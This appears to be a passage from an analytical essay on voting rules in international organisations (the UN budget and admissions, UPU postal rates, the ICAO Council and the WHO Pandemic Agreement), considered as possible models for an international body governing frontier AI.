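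Today the largest caucus is the Group of 77, in which developing countries coordinate their positions. It has more than 130 members, enough for a two-thirds majority if all of them attend and agree. Its members include oil exporters, island states threatened by rising seas and several large economies, so their agreement can't be assumed. The recorded votes on AI are a better guide than any index to how they divide on that subject. If they do all attend and vote together, no country outside the group, including the United States, has any voting power.

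When states vote in blocs, the index is a poor predictor of who will win, but votes are still counted the same way whether or not the states in a coalition are allies.

### Votes per head and the square root

When each state has one vote, people in less populous states have a much larger share of a vote than people in more populous ones. Tuvalu has one vote for about 9,800 inhabitants and India has one for 1.44 billion, so a Tuvaluan's share is about 146,500 times an Indian's.

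Penrose argued that this comparison exaggerates the gap. He imagined a world assembly in which each government votes as the majority of its citizens wishes. A citizen's influence then depends on the chance of swinging the national majority and on the power of the country's vote in the assembly. The chance of swinging the national majority falls only with the square root of the number of voters, so a voter in a country with four times as many voters has half the chance rather than a quarter.

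By this reasoning, a Tuvaluan has about 383 times (the square root of 146,500) as much influence as an Indian. Citizens would have equal influence if each state's voting power were proportional to the square root of its population. India would then need 383 times Tuvalu's power, which in a large assembly would take roughly 383 times as many votes.

Penrose's square-root weights would give China about 4.6 per cent of the votes and the United States about 2.3 per cent. Together they would have nearly seven times their current share, but only a fifth of what they would need to block a two-thirds decision. The weights correct for population, which has little to do with frontier AI.

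The argument has the same weakness as the index, because it assumes that each citizen votes as if by tossing a coin. Kurz and colleagues, whose work Petróczy reviews, found that square-root weights are fair only if citizens' preferences are independent. When opinion differs sharply between countries, weights proportional to population become fairer. Many governments also do not vote as most of their citizens wish, or never consult them.

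Equal votes also have a possible defence in this literature. Beisbart and Bovens considered a case in which everyone in a country has the same interests. A planner would then use weights proportional to population to maximize total benefit, but equal votes to give each person the same expected benefit, because people in a small country such as Tuvalu gain nothing from a proportional weight if their country is always outvoted. The assumption is extreme, but it fits issues on which a whole country stands to win or lose together, such as rising seas.

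### Schwartzberg's formula

Some reformers prefer to count several things at once. Schwartzberg (2004), in *Revitalizing the United Nations*, proposed to give each member a weighted vote equal to the average of three percentages:

weighted vote = (P + C + M) / 3

P is the member's share of the population of all members, and C is the share of the UN budget it pays. M is its share of the membership, which is the same for every state and represents sovereign equality. A rule of one state, one vote uses only M.

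With current data, the formula gives China about 12.7 per cent of the votes, the United States 8.9 per cent, India 6.5 per cent and Tuvalu 0.17 per cent. Tuvalu's weight comes almost entirely from M and is a third of its current share. The United States and China together would hold less than 22 per cent, so they would still be outvoted easily under a simple majority. But they could block a two-thirds decision with India, Japan and Germany, whereas today they need 63 partners.

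The formula also shows how far equal voting is from a compromise between people, money and states. In 2004 Schwartzberg calculated that the formula would reduce the voting weight of 158 of the 191 UN members. Their combined share of the votes would fall from 83 to 38 per cent, and the other 33 states would gain 45 per cent of all votes. Those states had about 79 per cent of the world's people and paid 92 per cent of the UN budget.

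The weights can change quickly, because a third of each one depends on the state's share of the budget. Schwartzberg's figures for 2004 gave China 7.7 per cent and Japan 7.3 per cent. China's weight has since risen by five percentage points, mostly because it pays a much larger part of the budget, and Japan's has fallen to about 3 per cent. The Global Governance Forum's *Rethinking democratic representation and decision-making within the United Nations* (2021) explains that the weights Lopez-Claros and colleagues proposed use a version of the same formula, with GDP in place of the budget share. On current data, this change would raise the United States to about 10 per cent and lower China to about 12 per cent, leaving their combined weight almost unchanged.

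Neither version of the formula includes a measure of AI. A designer could add a fourth term for compute, but that would give the states with the most compute more votes on the rules meant to restrain them, and every other state would have a reason to object.

Schwartzberg offered small states the same exchange as Weinschel, fewer votes in a stronger Assembly, and expected most of them to see its benefits. He thought 38 per cent of the votes in an Assembly with power was better than 83 per cent in one without it. If the small states voted together, they would also still have more than the third of the votes needed to block a decision. But the change required an amendment to the Charter, which needed the votes of 128 of the 191 members at the time. Even if all 33 states that stood to gain weight had voted for it, 95 others would have had to vote to reduce their own.

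They had reason to hesitate, because their equal votes already gave them some power. The UN General Assembly decides by equal vote how much each member must pay towards the UN's regular budget, and for 2025 to 2027 it set the United States' share at 22 per cent and China's at 20 per cent.

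## Binding decisions by equal vote: budgets, admissions and postal rates

The shares of 22 and 20 per cent are legal debts. Under Article 17 of the UN Charter, the General Assembly approves the budget and members must pay the expenses "as apportioned by the General Assembly", so a government that votes against the budget still owes its share. Equal votes also bind members when an assembly admits a new state, and when the Universal Postal Union (UPU) decides what post offices pay each other for delivering foreign mail. On each of these matters, majorities have lawfully overruled a great power, which then withheld money, left the organization or threatened to leave. Only some of these responses won concessions, though those concessions were large.

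### The power to send a bill

The UN's regular budget for 2026 is $3.45 billion, according to the Hindustan Times' *At United Nations, people were fetching shawls* (2026). At the current rates, the United States owes about $760 million of that and China about $690 million. The 129 members that owe the least could pass a budget by a two-thirds vote without anyone else, and together they owe roughly $59 million. If they added $100 million to the budget, the United States would pay $22 million of the increase, and each of the 28 members on the minimum rate would pay $1,000.

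The two countries pay roughly in line with their share of world GDP, so large payers object mainly to other states deciding how much to spend.

The first serious refusal to pay concerned peacekeeping. The General Assembly sent a force to the Middle East after the Suez crisis of 1956, and in 1960 the Security Council began a larger operation in the Congo. The Assembly divided the cost of both among all members. The Soviet Union refused to pay for either, and France refused to pay for the Congo. The Assembly then asked the International Court of Justice, the UN's highest court, whether these costs were "expenses of the Organization" under Article 17. In *Certain Expenses of the United Nations* (1962), the court advised by nine votes to five that they were.

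Some governments had argued that Article 17 covered only an "administrative" budget, for salaries and buildings. The Court pointed out that the same article uses the term "administrative budgets" for the UN's specialized agencies. It reasoned that the drafters would have used the same word for the UN's own budget if they had meant to limit it that way.

A more serious objection was that the Assembly can only recommend measures on peace and security, so it cannot oblige anyone to pay for them. The Court answered that some Assembly decisions have legal effect of their own, including those on the budget. When the Assembly apportions an expense, member states must pay their shares. The Assembly therefore cannot order a state to send soldiers to the Congo, but it can require that state to help pay for soldiers other governments send. The expense must serve one of the UN's purposes, but this test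 excludes very little because those purposes include peace, friendly relations, human rights, and economic and social goals.

The United States sided with the Assembly. In its written statement to the Court, *Financial Obligations of Members of the United Nations* (1962), it called the question one of "fundamental importance to the fiscal authority of the United Nations".

### The session without votes

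An advisory opinion does not bind governments, and the Soviet Union still refused to pay. By the time the Assembly met in December 1964, the Soviet Union owed enough to lose its vote under Article 19. The United States insisted on applying the rule. Soviet officials warned that their government would reconsider its participation in the UN if the rule was applied.

To avoid the confrontation, the Assembly went through almost the whole session without voting. It approved only what no member opposed, and delegations told its president privately which candidates they preferred for the Security Council. Albania eventually forced one procedural vote, which the United States chose to treat as irrelevant to Article 19.

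In August 1965 the American ambassador, Arthur Goldberg, gave up the demand. He added that if other members could make exceptions for themselves, the United States reserved the same option. The Soviet Union did not agree to pay off its peacekeeping debt until 1987. The Court's opinion had made it hard to deny that the debt was valid, but no one had a way to collect it.

### Weighted votes and resolution 41/213

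The United States used Goldberg's option twenty years later. In 1985 Congress passed an amendment by Senator Nancy Kassebaum and Representative Gerald Solomon that capped American payments at 20 per cent of the budgets of the UN and its specialized agencies. The United States then owed 25 per cent of the UN budget, so the cap meant withholding a fifth of its share. The cap was to remain until these organizations gave members votes on budgetary matters in proportion to their contributions. With a quarter of the votes, the United States could have blocked a two-thirds decision with partners holding only about another 9 per cent.

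The smaller payers had more than enough votes to stop the Charter amendment that weighted voting would have required, so the Assembly changed its procedure instead. Resolution 41/213, adopted without a vote in December 1986, required the Secretary-General to submit a budget outline with a total figure in the year before the budget itself. The Committee for Programme and Coordination, which then had 21 member states, would examine the outline and decide by consensus. The Assembly also urged the Fifth Committee, the budget committee on which every member sits, to seek the broadest possible agreement.

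The resolution left the Charter's voting provisions unchanged, so two-thirds of the members could still pass a budget over American objections. But any state on the smaller committee could now hold up agreement on the budget total. This gave the United States much of the protection that weighted votes would have provided, and it protected every other state on the committee equally, however little that state paid.

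The change had other causes besides American withholding. Japan had proposed the expert review that led to the resolution, and the Soviet Union also wanted to limit spending. Still, the threat to the UN's finances made agreement urgent, and in September 1988 President Reagan announced that the United States would release money it had held back. The Assembly has occasionally returned to voting since then. In December 2007 it passed the budget by 142 votes to 1, with the United States against.

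Congress later won a cut in the American share of the UN budget, a concession that is easier to measure. By 1999 arrears had again brought the United States close to losing its vote under Article 19. A law negotiated by Senators Jesse Helms and Joe Biden offered $926 million towards the debt if the UN met conditions that included this cut. In December 2000 the Assembly lowered the maximum share for any member from 25 to 22 per cent. Other members agreed to make up the difference because a smaller American contribution was worth more to the UN than a larger one that went unpaid.

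### The UN's cash in 2026

American arrears have grown again. The Hindustan Times reports that the UN collected a smaller share of its dues in 2025 than in any of the previous seven years and began 2026 with no cash reserves. By the end of April, members owed $2.8 billion to the regular budget, about four-fifths of a year's spending. The Jerusalem Post's *US plans $725 million payment towards large UN debt* (2026) notes that Secretary-General António Guterres had warned of "imminent financial collapse".

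In September the United States paid that $725 million, and another $102 million for peacekeeping. The payment helped, but Business Standard's *India flags high unpaid UN dues, raises concern over 2026 liquidity crunch* (2026) reports that members still owed the regular budget $1.46 billion in October, down from $1.87 billion a year earlier. India's delegate told the Fifth Committee that one member owed more than 90 per cent of the $1.46 billion, or at least $1.3 billion. He did not name the member, but it is evidently the United States, which still owes over $4 billion including peacekeeping.

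The Trump administration has cut foreign aid and left several international organizations, and the president presented lower UN spending as an achievement when he addressed the Assembly in September. These arrears, unlike the Soviet refusal, are not a response to one lost vote, but the effect on the budget is the same. The Assembly can authorize $3.45 billion by an overwhelming vote, but the Secretary-General can spend only the money the UN receives.

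Members have 30 days to pay, but only 55 paid on time in 2026. China paid $641 million towards the regular budget in September. Late payment is not refusal, but because two members owe so much of the money, when they pay largely determines how much the UN can do before the autumn.

### Admission to the UN

A vote to admit a state also binds the members that opposed it, who must then count the new member's vote as equal to their own. At the UN, Article 4 of the Charter opens membership to "peace-loving states" that accept the Charter's obligations and are able and willing to carry them out. It also requires a Security Council recommendation before the General Assembly can admit a state, which takes a two-thirds majority. One permanent member can therefore keep out a state that nearly every other government wants to admit.

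The early Soviet vetoes had this effect. Lopez-Claros and colleagues count only ten new members in the UN's first decade. To get round the veto, Argentina suggested that the General Assembly could admit a candidate even if the Security Council failed to recommend it. The Assembly asked the International Court of Justice, which advised in March 1950, by twelve votes to two, that the Assembly could not do this, because its decision had to rest on a recommendation and a veto meant that there was none. The Court recalled in 1962 that it had also relied on practice, since the UN's organs had consistently read Article 4 in this way.

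The Soviet Union could veto applicants that a majority of the Assembly supported, so the two sides eventually made a deal. In 1955 the UN admitted sixteen states together, including candidates from both camps as well as Spain, whose earlier ties to the Axis powers had kept it out.

The veto still stops applicants with very wide support. In April 2024 twelve of the Security Council's fifteen members voted to recommend Palestine for membership, but the United States vetoed the recommendation. Three weeks later the General Assembly declared, by 143 votes to 9 with 25 abstentions, that Palestine qualified. The Assembly gave the Palestinian delegation a seat among the members and the right to propose texts, but could not give it a vote.

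### Palestine at UNESCO

No state has a veto over admission to UNESCO, the UN's agency for education, science and culture. A state outside the UN needs a recommendation from UNESCO's Executive Board, whose 58 members have equal votes, and then a two-thirds majority in the General Conference, where every member state is represented. Although the United States voted against, the General Conference admitted Palestine on 31 October 2011 by 107 votes to 14, with 52 abstentions.

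The application succeeded because UNESCO does not count abstentions. Of the members that voted yes or no, 88 per cent were in favour. If abstentions had counted, the 107 yes votes would have been only 62 per cent of the 173 votes, and the application would have failed. The UPU is stricter and requires two-thirds of all its members to approve an applicant from outside the UN. In a postal ballot in 2019, 56 UPU members voted to admit Palestine and 7 voted against, but more than a hundred did not reply, and the application fell short of the 128 votes it needed.

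American laws of 1990 and 1994 prohibited payments to any UN agency that gave the Palestinians full membership before they had an internationally recognized state. The Obama administration therefore stopped paying UNESCO at once, although it wanted to stay and later asked Congress for permission to resume payments. The United States had been contributing 22 per cent of UNESCO's budget, about $80 million a year. The 107 governments voted for admission even though the threat was about as credible as a threat can be, since the penalty had been public for two decades and left the president no discretion.

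In November 2013 the United States lost its vote in UNESCO's General Conference because it had not paid its dues. It left UNESCO at the end of 2018 and returned in July 2023, after Congress allowed a waiver. In July 2025 it announced that it would leave again at the end of 2026 and gave Palestine's membership as one of its reasons. UNESCO had to cut posts and programmes after 2011, but it has kept Palestine as a member, found other donors and become much less dependent on American money.

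### What a post office pays to deliver a foreign packet

The UPU has 192 members with one vote each. Its Congress, which normally meets every four years, writes the rules of international mail, and a country that stays in the union has to apply them. From 1874, post offices delivered foreign letters without charging the sending country, on the theory that each letter would get a reply, so the costs would cancel out. *Terminal Dues*, a history published by the UPU (Schoorl, Linhares and Somasundram, 2021), describes how countries that received far more mail than they sent pressed for compensation, which the Tokyo Congress granted in 1969.

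Terminal dues are the fees that the sender's post office pays the delivering post office for letters and packets of up to 2 kilograms. The UPU sorts countries into groups, mainly by income per head, and post offices in poorer groups have generally paid less.

Take a 100-gram packet, perhaps a phone case, sent from China to the United States in 2018. The *Simple Terminal Dues Calculator* (2016), a spreadsheet by a critic of the system, projected the dues from the rates then under discussion. Its figures work out at about 74 cents for each packet plus $1.67 per kilogram:

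0.744 + (0.1 × 1.674) ≈ $0.91

For a packet of the same weight posted within the United States, the spreadsheet gives a comparable charge of $1.94. This is the retail price less 30 per cent for the work that the sender's post office does on a foreign packet. An American seller would have paid the full retail price, about $2.77. Dues on the same packet would have been $1.21 from Germany and about 63 cents from India.

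Some of the errors favored the United States. By the same projection, a 20-gram letter from Germany would bring in 54 cents, against a comparable domestic charge of 36. But online shopping was filling the international mail with packets. *Terminal Dues in the Age of Ecommerce*, a December 2015 report by the Office of Inspector General of the United States Postal Service (USPS), found that low dues helped China Post and Chinese online shops at the expense of USPS and American retailers. Losses on inbound mail rose from $66 million in 2012 to $135 million in 2016, according to *International Mail* (2024), a study by Congress's auditors at the Government Accountability Office (GAO). American consumers gained from the cheap postage, while companies such as FedEx and UPS faced a subsidized competitor.

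The United States had helped to keep the dues low. In 2010 USPS earned a surplus of $275 million on international mail, and American delegates voted with developing countries against higher rates. The State Department also welcomed the rates the UPU adopted in 2016. In 2018 the United States was therefore objecting partly to a policy it had supported while the policy was profitable.

### The Geneva congress of 2019

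On 17 October 2018 the Trump administration gave a year's notice that it would leave the Universal Postal Union (UPU), but offered to stay if the union changed the rates. By June 2019, 128 members, two-thirds of the total, had agreed to hold a special Congress before the next regular one, according to the UPU's *UPU member countries vote to hold Geneva Extraordinary Congress on terminal dues* (2019). The special Congress opened in Geneva on 24 September, about three weeks before the American withdrawal was due.

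The United States proposed "Option B", which would have let every country set its own rates for packets from 2020. Delegates rejected it in a secret ballot on the first day of their meeting. The Universal Postal Union's *UPU member countries narrow options on remuneration rates by rejecting Option B* (2019) gives the result as 57 in favour, 78 against and 9 abstentions. CEP-Research's *UPU members reject US-backed option to shake up terminal dues* (2019) reports that delegates had expected fewer votes in favour. South Africa had attached an amendment to the proposal to protect small post offices from steep increases, and other countries besides the United States were also losing money on packets.

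The next morning the Congress adjourned so that delegations could bargain. According to NALC, the American letter carriers' union, the United States, China and a group of European countries worked out a compromise, which about thirty countries then helped amend. The Congress adopted this "Option V" by acclamation, without counting votes.

Countries that received more than 75,000 tonnes of letter post a year could set their own packet rates from 1 July 2020, according to the Universal Postal Union's *UPU member countries reach unanimous agreement on postal remuneration rates* (2019). Only the United States met that threshold. It also agreed to contribute $8 million a year to the UPU for five years, though Peter Navarro, who led its delegation, denied that it was buying the deal. Under the terms in the UPU's *Factsheet* (2019), countries that sent mail to a country that had set its own rates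 early could set their own in return. All other members could do so from January 2021, and countries with very little mail kept lower rates. The United States then revoked its notice of withdrawal.

The agreement limited how far rates could rise. Revenue from a country's self-declared rates could not exceed what 70 per cent of its domestic tariffs would bring in. Schoorl and colleagues also list yearly limits of 15 to 17 per cent on increases from 2021 to 2025, which together would allow rates to roughly double. The yearly limits began after the United States had set its first rates. Parcel and Postal Technology International gives these as $2.87 for each packet plus $3.95 per kilogram. The dues on the 100-gram packet therefore became

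2.87 + (0.1 × 3.95) ≈ $3.27,

more than three and a half times the figure projected for 2018. This is also well above the domestic charge in the 2016 spreadsheet. Part of the reason may be that the 70 per cent ceiling applies to revenue from packets of all weights together, so a light packet can cost more than 70 per cent of its own domestic postage.

The United States got the power it wanted, but the commercial result was mixed. GAO found that international mail now covered its costs. But the number of items fell from about 1 billion in 2017 to 355 million in 2022. USPS officials blamed the fall mainly on the new rates, though the pandemic and new customs laws also reduced the mail. Government Executive (2024) reports that revenue fell by $1 billion, or 37 per cent, over the same years. American businesses that sent goods abroad by post also faced higher prices.

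The UPU kept self-declared rates at its Abidjan Congress in 2021 and agreed to remove the differences between country groups by 2025. The United States is still a member. In August 2025 it ended the duty exemption for low-value parcels, and dozens of foreign post offices suspended deliveries because they had no system for collecting the new duties. Postal traffic to the United States fell by about 80 per cent within a week. The United States ended the exemption under its own customs law, on which the UPU's Congress has no vote.

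### Which refusals worked

The United States won a lower share of the UN budget, a consensus procedure and control over its postal rates by withholding money or threatening to leave. The same pressure did not change Palestine's membership of UNESCO. Money is easier to bargain over than membership, because an assembly can lower a share from 25 to 22 per cent, or let one country raise its rates six months before the others. A state is either a member or not, and expelling Palestine would have forced many governments to reverse a public vote on a cause they supported.

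How badly the other members need the state that refuses also matters. UNESCO could run a smaller programme without American money, but the UPU would have lost a large part of the network that makes membership valuable. Schoorl and colleagues calculate that 220 postal operators would need 24,090 bilateral arrangements to replace the common system. Leaving would also have forced the United States to negotiate its own arrangements with all the others, so both sides had a reason to settle in Geneva.

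An AI agency financed on the UN scale would get 42 per cent of its money from the United States and China. If the other members outvoted them on limits to frontier AI, the two countries could withhold enough money to stop most of the agency's work, including any inspections to enforce those limits.

Small states cannot respond to a lost vote in the same way. A member on the minimum rate owes about $34,500 a year to the UN's regular budget, and the organization can easily manage without the money. If that member stops paying for long enough, it loses its vote. The Soviet Union's arrears passed the same limit in 1964, but the Assembly stopped voting rather than enforce the rule.

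## ICAO: an equal Assembly and a Council that favours aviation powers

The International Civil Aviation Organization (ICAO) does enforce its rule on arrears. When its Assembly met in Montreal in September 2025, six of its 193 members had lost their vote over unpaid dues, according to ICAO's minutes. Two more had not sent valid credentials, so 185 states could vote. Russia and Venezuela complained that sanctions kept some willing members from paying.

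The most important votes these states cast were in elections to the Council. ICAO's founding treaty is the *Convention on International Civil Aviation* (1944), usually called the Chicago Convention. Article 48 gives every member one vote in the Assembly. But the Council adopts the technical standards for civil aviation, and about four in five members have no seat there. Article 50 requires the Assembly to give particular weight to aviation powers when it elects the Council.

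### Three groups of seats

The Assembly elects Council members every three years in three groups, after setting a maximum number of seats for each. The table uses the list of winners in CAPA's *ICAO Assembly elects new ICAO Council member states* (2025).

| Group under Article 50 | Maximum seats set for 2025 | States elected in 2025 |
|---|---|---|
| States of chief importance in air transport | 11 | 10: Australia, Brazil, Canada, China, France, Germany, Italy, Japan, United Kingdom, United States |
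| Other states that contribute most to facilities for international air navigation | 12 | 12: Argentina, Colombia, Denmark, Egypt, India, Mexico, Nigeria, Saudi Arabia, Singapore, South Africa, Spain, Switzerland |
| Other states needed to represent all major regions | 13 | 14: Angola, Belize, Cuba, Ecuador, Equatorial Guinea, Malaysia, Mali, Morocco, Poland, Qatar, South Korea, Uganda, United Arab Emirates, Uruguay |

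The Convention has no numerical test for "chief importance", such as a minimum number of passengers or aircraft. States choose which group to stand in, and the Assembly decides by secret ballot. A state that fails in one group can stand in the next. ICAO has followed these basic rules since its first election in 1947. The United Arab Emirates holds a regional seat, although Dubai's airport handles more international passengers than any other.

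Each Council member has one vote, so Belize's vote counts as much as the United States's. The rules favour aviation powers only in the choice of members. The United States and China together have about 1 per cent of the votes in the Assembly and 5 per cent in the Council, which now has 40 seats.

The Council had 36 seats until 12 June 2026, when an amendment increased the number to 40. The Assembly approved the amendment in October 2016 to achieve "better balance" through wider representation, according to the UK government's *Protocol relating to an amendment to Article 50(a)* (2022). The amendment needed 128 ratifications, and Ecuador provided the last one almost ten years later, as ATC News reports in *International community enhances governance of global aviation*.

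This was the fifth enlargement. The original Council had 21 seats, according to ICAO's *Administrative Package for Ratification of the Protocol Amending Article 50 (A)* (2016). That was enough for 40 per cent of the 52 states that signed the Convention in Chicago. Although the Council has grown, its 40 seats are now enough for only 21 per cent of members.

### How ICAO makes a standard

After Malaysia Airlines Flight MH370 disappeared in March 2014, ICAO wrote a standard that requires airlines to track large passenger aircraft at least every 15 minutes over the ocean. Such a standard usually begins with a proposal from a government, an industry body or ICAO's own staff, and the Air Navigation Commission normally refers the proposal to a panel of specialists. The Council appoints the Commission's members from people nominated by states, and the Convention requires them to have experience in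 aeronautics.

When the panel has a draft, the Commission reviews it, and ICAO sends it to all member states and interested international organizations. They usually have three months to comment. A state without a Council seat can influence the text at this stage, but only if it has engineers with time to read it. The Commission then revises the draft and passes it to the Council.

Under Article 90, the Council can adopt a standard only with the votes of two-thirds of all its members, which now means 27 of 40. Abstaining or staying away has the same effect as voting against, so 14 members can block a standard. The ten states elected for their chief importance in air transport therefore cannot adopt or block one on their own. The Council adopted the tracking standard in November 2015, and it applied to airlines from November 2018.

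The other ICAO members can still reject what the Council adopts. A standard takes effect after three months, or a longer period set by the Council, unless a majority of members register their disapproval before then. ICAO has 193 members, so rejection requires 97 objections. Each government must send its own objection rather than vote at a meeting, so one that dislikes a standard but does not reply is in effect counted as accepting it. No majority appears ever to have rejected a standard this way.

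A single state can more easily opt out of a standard on its own. Under Article 38, a state that cannot or does not want to follow a standard must notify ICAO of the difference between its rules and the standard. When the Council amends a standard, states have 60 days to give notice. ICAO then informs the other members. The United States often uses this right, and its aviation authority publishes a long list of the American differences.

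Using this right can limit a country's flights abroad. Under Article 33, other countries must recognize a state's pilot licences and airworthiness certificates only if its requirements at least match ICAO's minimum standards. If a country gives notice that it requires less pilot training than the standards do, other governments may refuse to let those pilots into their airspace. A country with stricter rules than ICAO's keeps its right to recognition. Airlines from Taiwan, which ICAO excludes, also need to meet the standards to fly abroad.

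Over the high seas, Article 12 applies the rules of flight made under the Convention, and no state can opt out. Twenty-seven Council members can bind the other 166 members of ICAO to these rules, including states that voted against them or had no vote, unless 97 governments object in time. The two largest powers, the United States and China, have no veto.

### What the Assembly decides

The Assembly cannot adopt or repeal a standard. It can delegate some of its own powers to the Council and take them back, but the Council's power to adopt standards comes directly from the Convention. The members would have to amend the Convention to take that power away, and the enlargement of the Council shows how long an amendment can take.

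Besides electing the Council, the Assembly approves the budget and divides the cost among members. Asian Aviation's *ICAO Assembly News in Brief* reports that the Assembly approved the 2026 to 2028 budget at its 2025 session. The Assembly also examines the Council's reports, sets general policy and can give the Council directions, which Article 54 requires the Council to carry out.

General policy sometimes leads to standards. In 2016 the Assembly agreed on CORSIA, a scheme under which airlines offset some of the growth in emissions from international flights. It asked the Council to write the detailed rules, and the Council adopted them as standards in 2018. The Assembly got binding rules on a subject it had chosen, but adopting them required the votes of two-thirds of the Council.

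Besides its work on technical standards, the Council appoints ICAO's secretary general and decides disputes between members about the Convention. In May 2025 it found that Russia had failed to meet its obligations under international air law when Malaysia Airlines Flight MH17 was shot down over Ukraine in 2014. Russia had no seat on the Council at the time of the decision because the Assembly had not re-elected it.

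### Russia's failed elections

In October 2022, seven months after Russia's full-scale invasion of Ukraine, eleven candidates stood for the eleven Council seats reserved for states of chief importance in air transport. Each voter could choose up to eleven names, so the candidates were not competing with one another. Ten were elected, but Russia received only 80 of the 86 votes it needed, according to FlightGlobal, an aviation news service.

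Governments had aviation-related reasons to vote against Russia. It had registered hundreds of leased foreign aircraft that were still registered in other countries, although the Convention forbids dual registration. FlightGlobal nevertheless considers it almost certain that Russia lacked support because governments disapproved of the war.

After losing its seat on the ICAO Council, Russia asked for another ballot. Aviacionaldia's *Russia loses its seat on the ICAO Council* (2022) reports that the Assembly's president, Poppy Khoza of South Africa, called the circumstances "unprecedented". France's representative replied that countries do not ask for another vote at home when they dislike the result.

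Russia had a better legal argument than this reply suggests. Rule 60 of the Assembly's rules calls for another ballot among the unsuccessful candidates if too few states win a majority, and Russia was the only unsuccessful candidate. But the Assembly sets only a maximum for each group, so Russia's opponents could argue that the Assembly did not have to fill the seat. Russia ended the session without a place on the Council.

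Russia tried again to win back a Council seat on 27 September 2025 and received 87 votes, six fewer than it needed, according to The Herald's *Russia fails to win back UN aviation council seat in rebuke* (2025). More states voted than in 2022, and Russia's share was about 47 per cent both times. The first group again had one member fewer than planned, and the regional group had one more.

The counting method made it harder for Russia to win election. A candidate needs votes from more than half of the states that submit a ballot, so a ballot that omits its name counts against it. A government that left Russia off its ballot to stay neutral therefore had the same effect as one that wanted to punish it, whereas an abstention in the UN General Assembly does not count as a vote against. Because the ballot is secret, nobody can tell how many governments omitted Russia to stay neutral.

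ICAO held an extraordinary Assembly in November 2026 to fill the four new seats. allAfrica's *Ethiopia Wins Seat On Expanded UN Aviation Council With 133 Votes* reports 133 votes each for Ethiopia and Türkiye, 125 for Oman and 110 for Indonesia. Kazakhstan came fifth with 78 votes from the 158 states that took part, according to the Kazakh news report *Итоги выборов в Совет ИКАО* from Lifenews.kz. It was two votes short of a majority, but two more votes would not have won it one of the four seats.

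Russia did not stand. Ukraine's transport ministry, cited by Interfax-Ukraine, credits pressure from Ukraine, the United States and European governments for the decision. The ministry has an interest in claiming this success, and two previous defeats could also have discouraged Russia.

### How safe the United States and China are

The United States has sat on the Council since the first election. China has won a seat in the group of chief importance eight times in a row since 2004, according to GMT8 Press' *China was re-elected as a Category 1 council member* (2025), which cites China's aviation authority. From 1974 until 2004, China held a seat in the second group.

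Neither country appears to have come close to losing in recent elections. FlightGlobal reported that each of the ten winners in 2022 received between 147 and 152 votes. These figures conflict with ICAO's own count, but each winner would still have been elected with sixty fewer votes than FlightGlobal reported.

About half of the voting states would have had to leave the United States off their ballots to remove it from the Council in 2025. If it had lost in the first group, it could have stood in the second and then in the regional group. Governments would have had to reject it three times, and most of them want American airports, airlines and regulators to follow the standards they help to write.

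Russia's aviation industry was also important, but other countries could do without it much more easily. Sanctions had already cut Russian airlines off from many Western countries and from the makers of most of their large aircraft. Russia's defeat shows that a major aviation power can lose its seat, but it is weak evidence that the Assembly would vote out a country at the centre of world aviation. Russia was also an unusually unpopular candidate because it had invaded its neighbour, yet almost half the voters still supported it.

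### Control through elections

One could read ICAO as an equal Assembly that controls an unequal Council. States that do not regularly sit on the Council still vote on who does, and no aviation power is guaranteed a seat. This gives them more control over the aviation powers on the Council than UN members have over the permanent members of the Security Council.

The elections also affect which standards can pass. Even if all ten states in the first group agree, they need 17 other Council members to adopt a standard. Many of those members come from the regional group, and all of them need votes from the wider membership to stay on the Council. A regional member that ignored its neighbours during its three-year term would risk losing its seat.

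But elections are a poor way to control individual standards. The Assembly can replace a Council member, but the standards that member supported stay in force. A small state may also dislike one standard but want to keep most of the Council. A small state that is outvoted or has no seat can give notice of a difference or try to persuade 96 other governments to object. Objecting to a technical text takes expertise, and even voting in Montreal takes some effort, since ICAO requires states to vote in person and nobody may represent more than one state. In November 2026, 35 members did not vote, including any that had lost the right to vote.

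Equal votes give the majority firm control over who sits on the Council but weak control over what the Council then does. Critics could conclude that equality is confined to the least important matters, but that would go too far, because members have to pay their share of the budget and the Council's membership determines who can adopt or block standards.

The aviation powers have only a modest voting advantage. The United States and China would need 12 other Council members to block a standard, and the same would be true in the AI organization modelled on ICAO that some have proposed. Outside the high seas, Article 38 protects them better, because it lets either of them depart from a standard by sending a notice, without a vote.

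## The World Health Assembly and a treaty adopted without the United States

Members of the World Health Organization (WHO) can also opt out of some rules by letter. In July 2025 the United States rejected amendments to the International Health Regulations, the rules on how governments report and respond to outbreaks. The World Health Assembly had adopted the Pandemic Agreement two months earlier, but a WHO treaty binds only the states that accept it, so the United States could stay out without sending a letter. In January 2026 the United States left WHO.

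WHO had 194 members when the Assembly adopted the treaty, each with one vote. Taiwan, an observer until 2016, had no seat.

### Treaty or regulation

When governments agreed in December 2021 to negotiate on pandemics, they left the legal form open. WHO (2025) recalls in the resolution adopting the treaty that they aimed to adopt an instrument under Article 19 of WHO's Constitution, which covers conventions and agreements, "or under other provisions". The main alternative was a regulation under Article 21. The choice mattered most for governments that would take no action after adoption, because only a regulation would bind them.

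However, Article 21 covers five subjects: measures against the international spread of disease, the naming of diseases and causes of death, diagnostic standards, the safety and potency of medicines in international trade, and their advertising and labelling. Article 19 lets WHO adopt a convention on any matter within its competence. Many governments wanted rules on vaccine production, technology and money, which would have been hard to fit under Article 21. Governments worried about sovereignty also had good reason to prefer a convention, because it required their consent.

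The Assembly had used Article 19 for a treaty only once before, according to *World Health Assembly adopts historic Pandemic Agreement* (2025) from PAHO, WHO's regional office for the Americas. That treaty was the 2003 tobacco convention, which the United States signed in 2004 but has never ratified.

### Three years of talks

The main bargain in the talks was between countries where new diseases are likely to appear and countries that make vaccines. The first group would quickly share samples and genetic sequences of dangerous pathogens. In return, companies that used this material would share the resulting vaccines, tests and treatments. African governments were especially aggrieved because they had shared pathogens in the past and often got little back.

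IISD's *WHO Member States Adopt Pandemic Agreement* (2025) reports 13 formal rounds of negotiation before delegates finished the text on 16 April 2025, almost a year after their first deadline. American negotiators took part until 20 January 2025, when President Trump returned to office, ordered them to stop and began the country's withdrawal from WHO. His order also stated that the United States would not be bound by the treaty or the amended health regulations.

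By then, countries with large drug industries had protected themselves well. The treaty calls for the transfer of technology only "as mutually agreed", which a footnote defines as willingly undertaken. Governments must prepare national plans against pandemics, but only as far as their resources allow. The treaty's members can later adopt guidelines and recommendations on prevention, but these will not be binding. In *Pandemic Agreement Adopted by Vote; All Eyes on PABS Annex* (2025), Third World Network, an advocacy group for developing countries, blames the European Union (EU) for many of the compromises.

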